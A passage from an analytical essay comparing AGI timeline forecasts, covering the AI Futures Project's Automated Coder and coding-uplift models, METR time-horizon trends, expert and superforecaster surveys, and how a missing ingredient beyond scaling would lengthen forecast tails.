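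In a forecast like this, the remaining wait also gets longer if AGI doesn't arrive. After five years without AGI, the forecaster's 50% confidence that scaling suffices would fall to 28%, because scaling would probably have produced AGI by then if it could. With a = 9, the median remaining wait would be about eight years, nearly twice the original estimate.

Applying this to real data risks counting breakthroughs twice. METR's trend since 2019 already includes the effects of chat training and reasoning training, so extending it assumes that developers will keep making advances of that size. The second route should include only advances larger than those in the trend.

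### The AI Futures forecasts

Few published forecasts have a separate term for a missing ingredient, so readers have to look for it in the assumptions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes its assumptions in the most detail. Its model predicts when AI companies will reach a much narrower milestone than AGI. The group calls this milestone an Automated Coder and defines it as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

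The original model extended METR's time horizons until they reached a required length. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that cut brings the forecast forward by a little over six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so roughly a third of the shift came from his new view of how much ability is enough, and the rest from faster progress and other changes. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

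The required horizon is the only part of the method that could reflect a missing ingredient. If agents did well on METR's tasks but lacked something a software team needs, the required horizon would have to be longer, or no horizon would be long enough. By August the AI Futures Project listed this problem among the method's huge weaknesses, saying it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

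The group's new favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. This method doesn't require guessing a horizon, but its estimate of current uplift relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate it.

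In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that eventually passes 100%. The forecasters considered a curve that stays below 100%, leaving some important coding tasks that people always do better, but rejected it as unrealistic. That is reasonable over a long enough period, but it means the model can't represent a gap that no amount of effective compute would close.

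The authors adjust the results afterwards to allow for such things. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

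Measured from August 2026, Kokotajlo's 90% date is about three times as far away as his median, the same ratio as in the invented trend forecast. The ratio is about ten for Brendan Halstead and 13 for Lifland, similar to the ratios in the forecasts that allow for a gap. Halstead thought the model's 70% probability by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown limitations of the model and possible data shortages.

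A forecast can have a long tail for reasons other than a missing ingredient. In a reply to a reader, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters explained that compute and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. The forecaster added that if progress disappointed, the group might become less certain of the date despite having more data.

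### The November revision

Lifland and Halstead had both used unknown factors mainly as a reason to expect later dates, but the next surprise suggested earlier ones. The group read METR's November report on Anthropic as implying that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

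Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They define this as roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a far stricter standard than what most people mean by AGI. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

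The group extended the new data in several ways. Simple trends in research taste (skill at choosing what to try), in how much staff say AI speeds up their work, and in the share of work that Anthropic has automated gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they all depend on AI taking over what people still contribute at the same rate as it took over the earlier parts. If the last part needs a different kind of learning, all of these dates could be too early.

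The data are also thin. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR also gave a wide range, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents OpenAI's and Google's figures on real work, which suggest slower progress than these forecasts require.

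In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the group was moving in the right direction but possibly too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complained that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He also wanted plans that would still work if none arrived in 2027, since a small change in an exponential growth rate can shift the arrival date by a lot.

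### Panels and surveys

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

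Many reports quote 2050 as the panel's date for AGI, but that date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 0.8 to include it gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

The experts seem to have expressed doubt about LLMs more by choosing later dates than by widening their range. Measured from 2026, their 75% date is three times as far away as their 25% date, about the same ratio as in the invented trend forecast. Under Alexander's rule, the 75% date would be nine times as far away. If the experts think that AGI needs a discovery, they are surprisingly sure that the discovery won't come soon. But these figures describe a typical panelist, and disagreement between panelists would widen the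 whole panel's range.

The panel has also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median expert expected the horizon to pass eight hours in 2030, but at a doubling time of four months, it would grow from 3.1 to eight hours in less than six months. This is a good reason to distrust the panel's forecasts of LLM trends. It is a weaker reason to distrust its AGI forecasts, because someone can underestimate the trend and still be right that it doesn't lead to AGI. The survey also came before METR's November report.

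In a 2025 survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI, according to RAISE Summit, a conference organiser. The question was about the method, not the date, though people often cite the result as evidence for long timelines. If we crudely convert the result into a 24% chance that scaling suffices and use that in the invented forecast, the median rises from 4.2 years to about 6 with a = 9, and from 5.5 to about 9.5 with a = 16. A large majority doubting that scaling is enough is therefore compatible with quite short timelines, provided that breakthroughs are frequent.

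Two analyses draw opposite conclusions from the same gap in models' abilities. Both use a definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores models on a range of human mental abilities. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* reports scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. At that pace, a model would reach 100% in early 2029. The article identifies visual processing and continual learning as the largest remaining weaknesses but argues that developers can solve both. *Continual Learning* cites the same scores but argues that the arrival of AGI is impossible to predict, because models have made practically no progress on storing long-term memories.

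The second reading is right that an average score can't show when the last ability will arrive. If long-term memory counted for a tenth of the score, a model without it could rise steadily to 90% and stay there. But concluding that the date can't be forecast goes too far, because forecasters can still estimate the probability that an ability with no trend will arrive by a given date, as Alexander tries to do with his rule. They could then use the trend for the abilities that are improving and a separate probability distribution for the one that isn't.

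Forecasts define AGI differently, which makes their dates hard to compare. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, requires its "first general AI system" to pass a long Turing test and to control a robot that assembles a model car, among other things. A gap in robotics could delay that date by years without slowing the automation of AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of expert forecasters and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates in recent years. It argues that none of the forecasts is especially reliable, so they don't settle whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

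Single probabilities leave out even more. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. He raised it during a run of scientific results produced with LLMs, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that had passed its main technical checks but mathematicians did not yet fully understand. The remaining 35% could mean that he expects AGI a year or two later, or that he thinks it may need a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.
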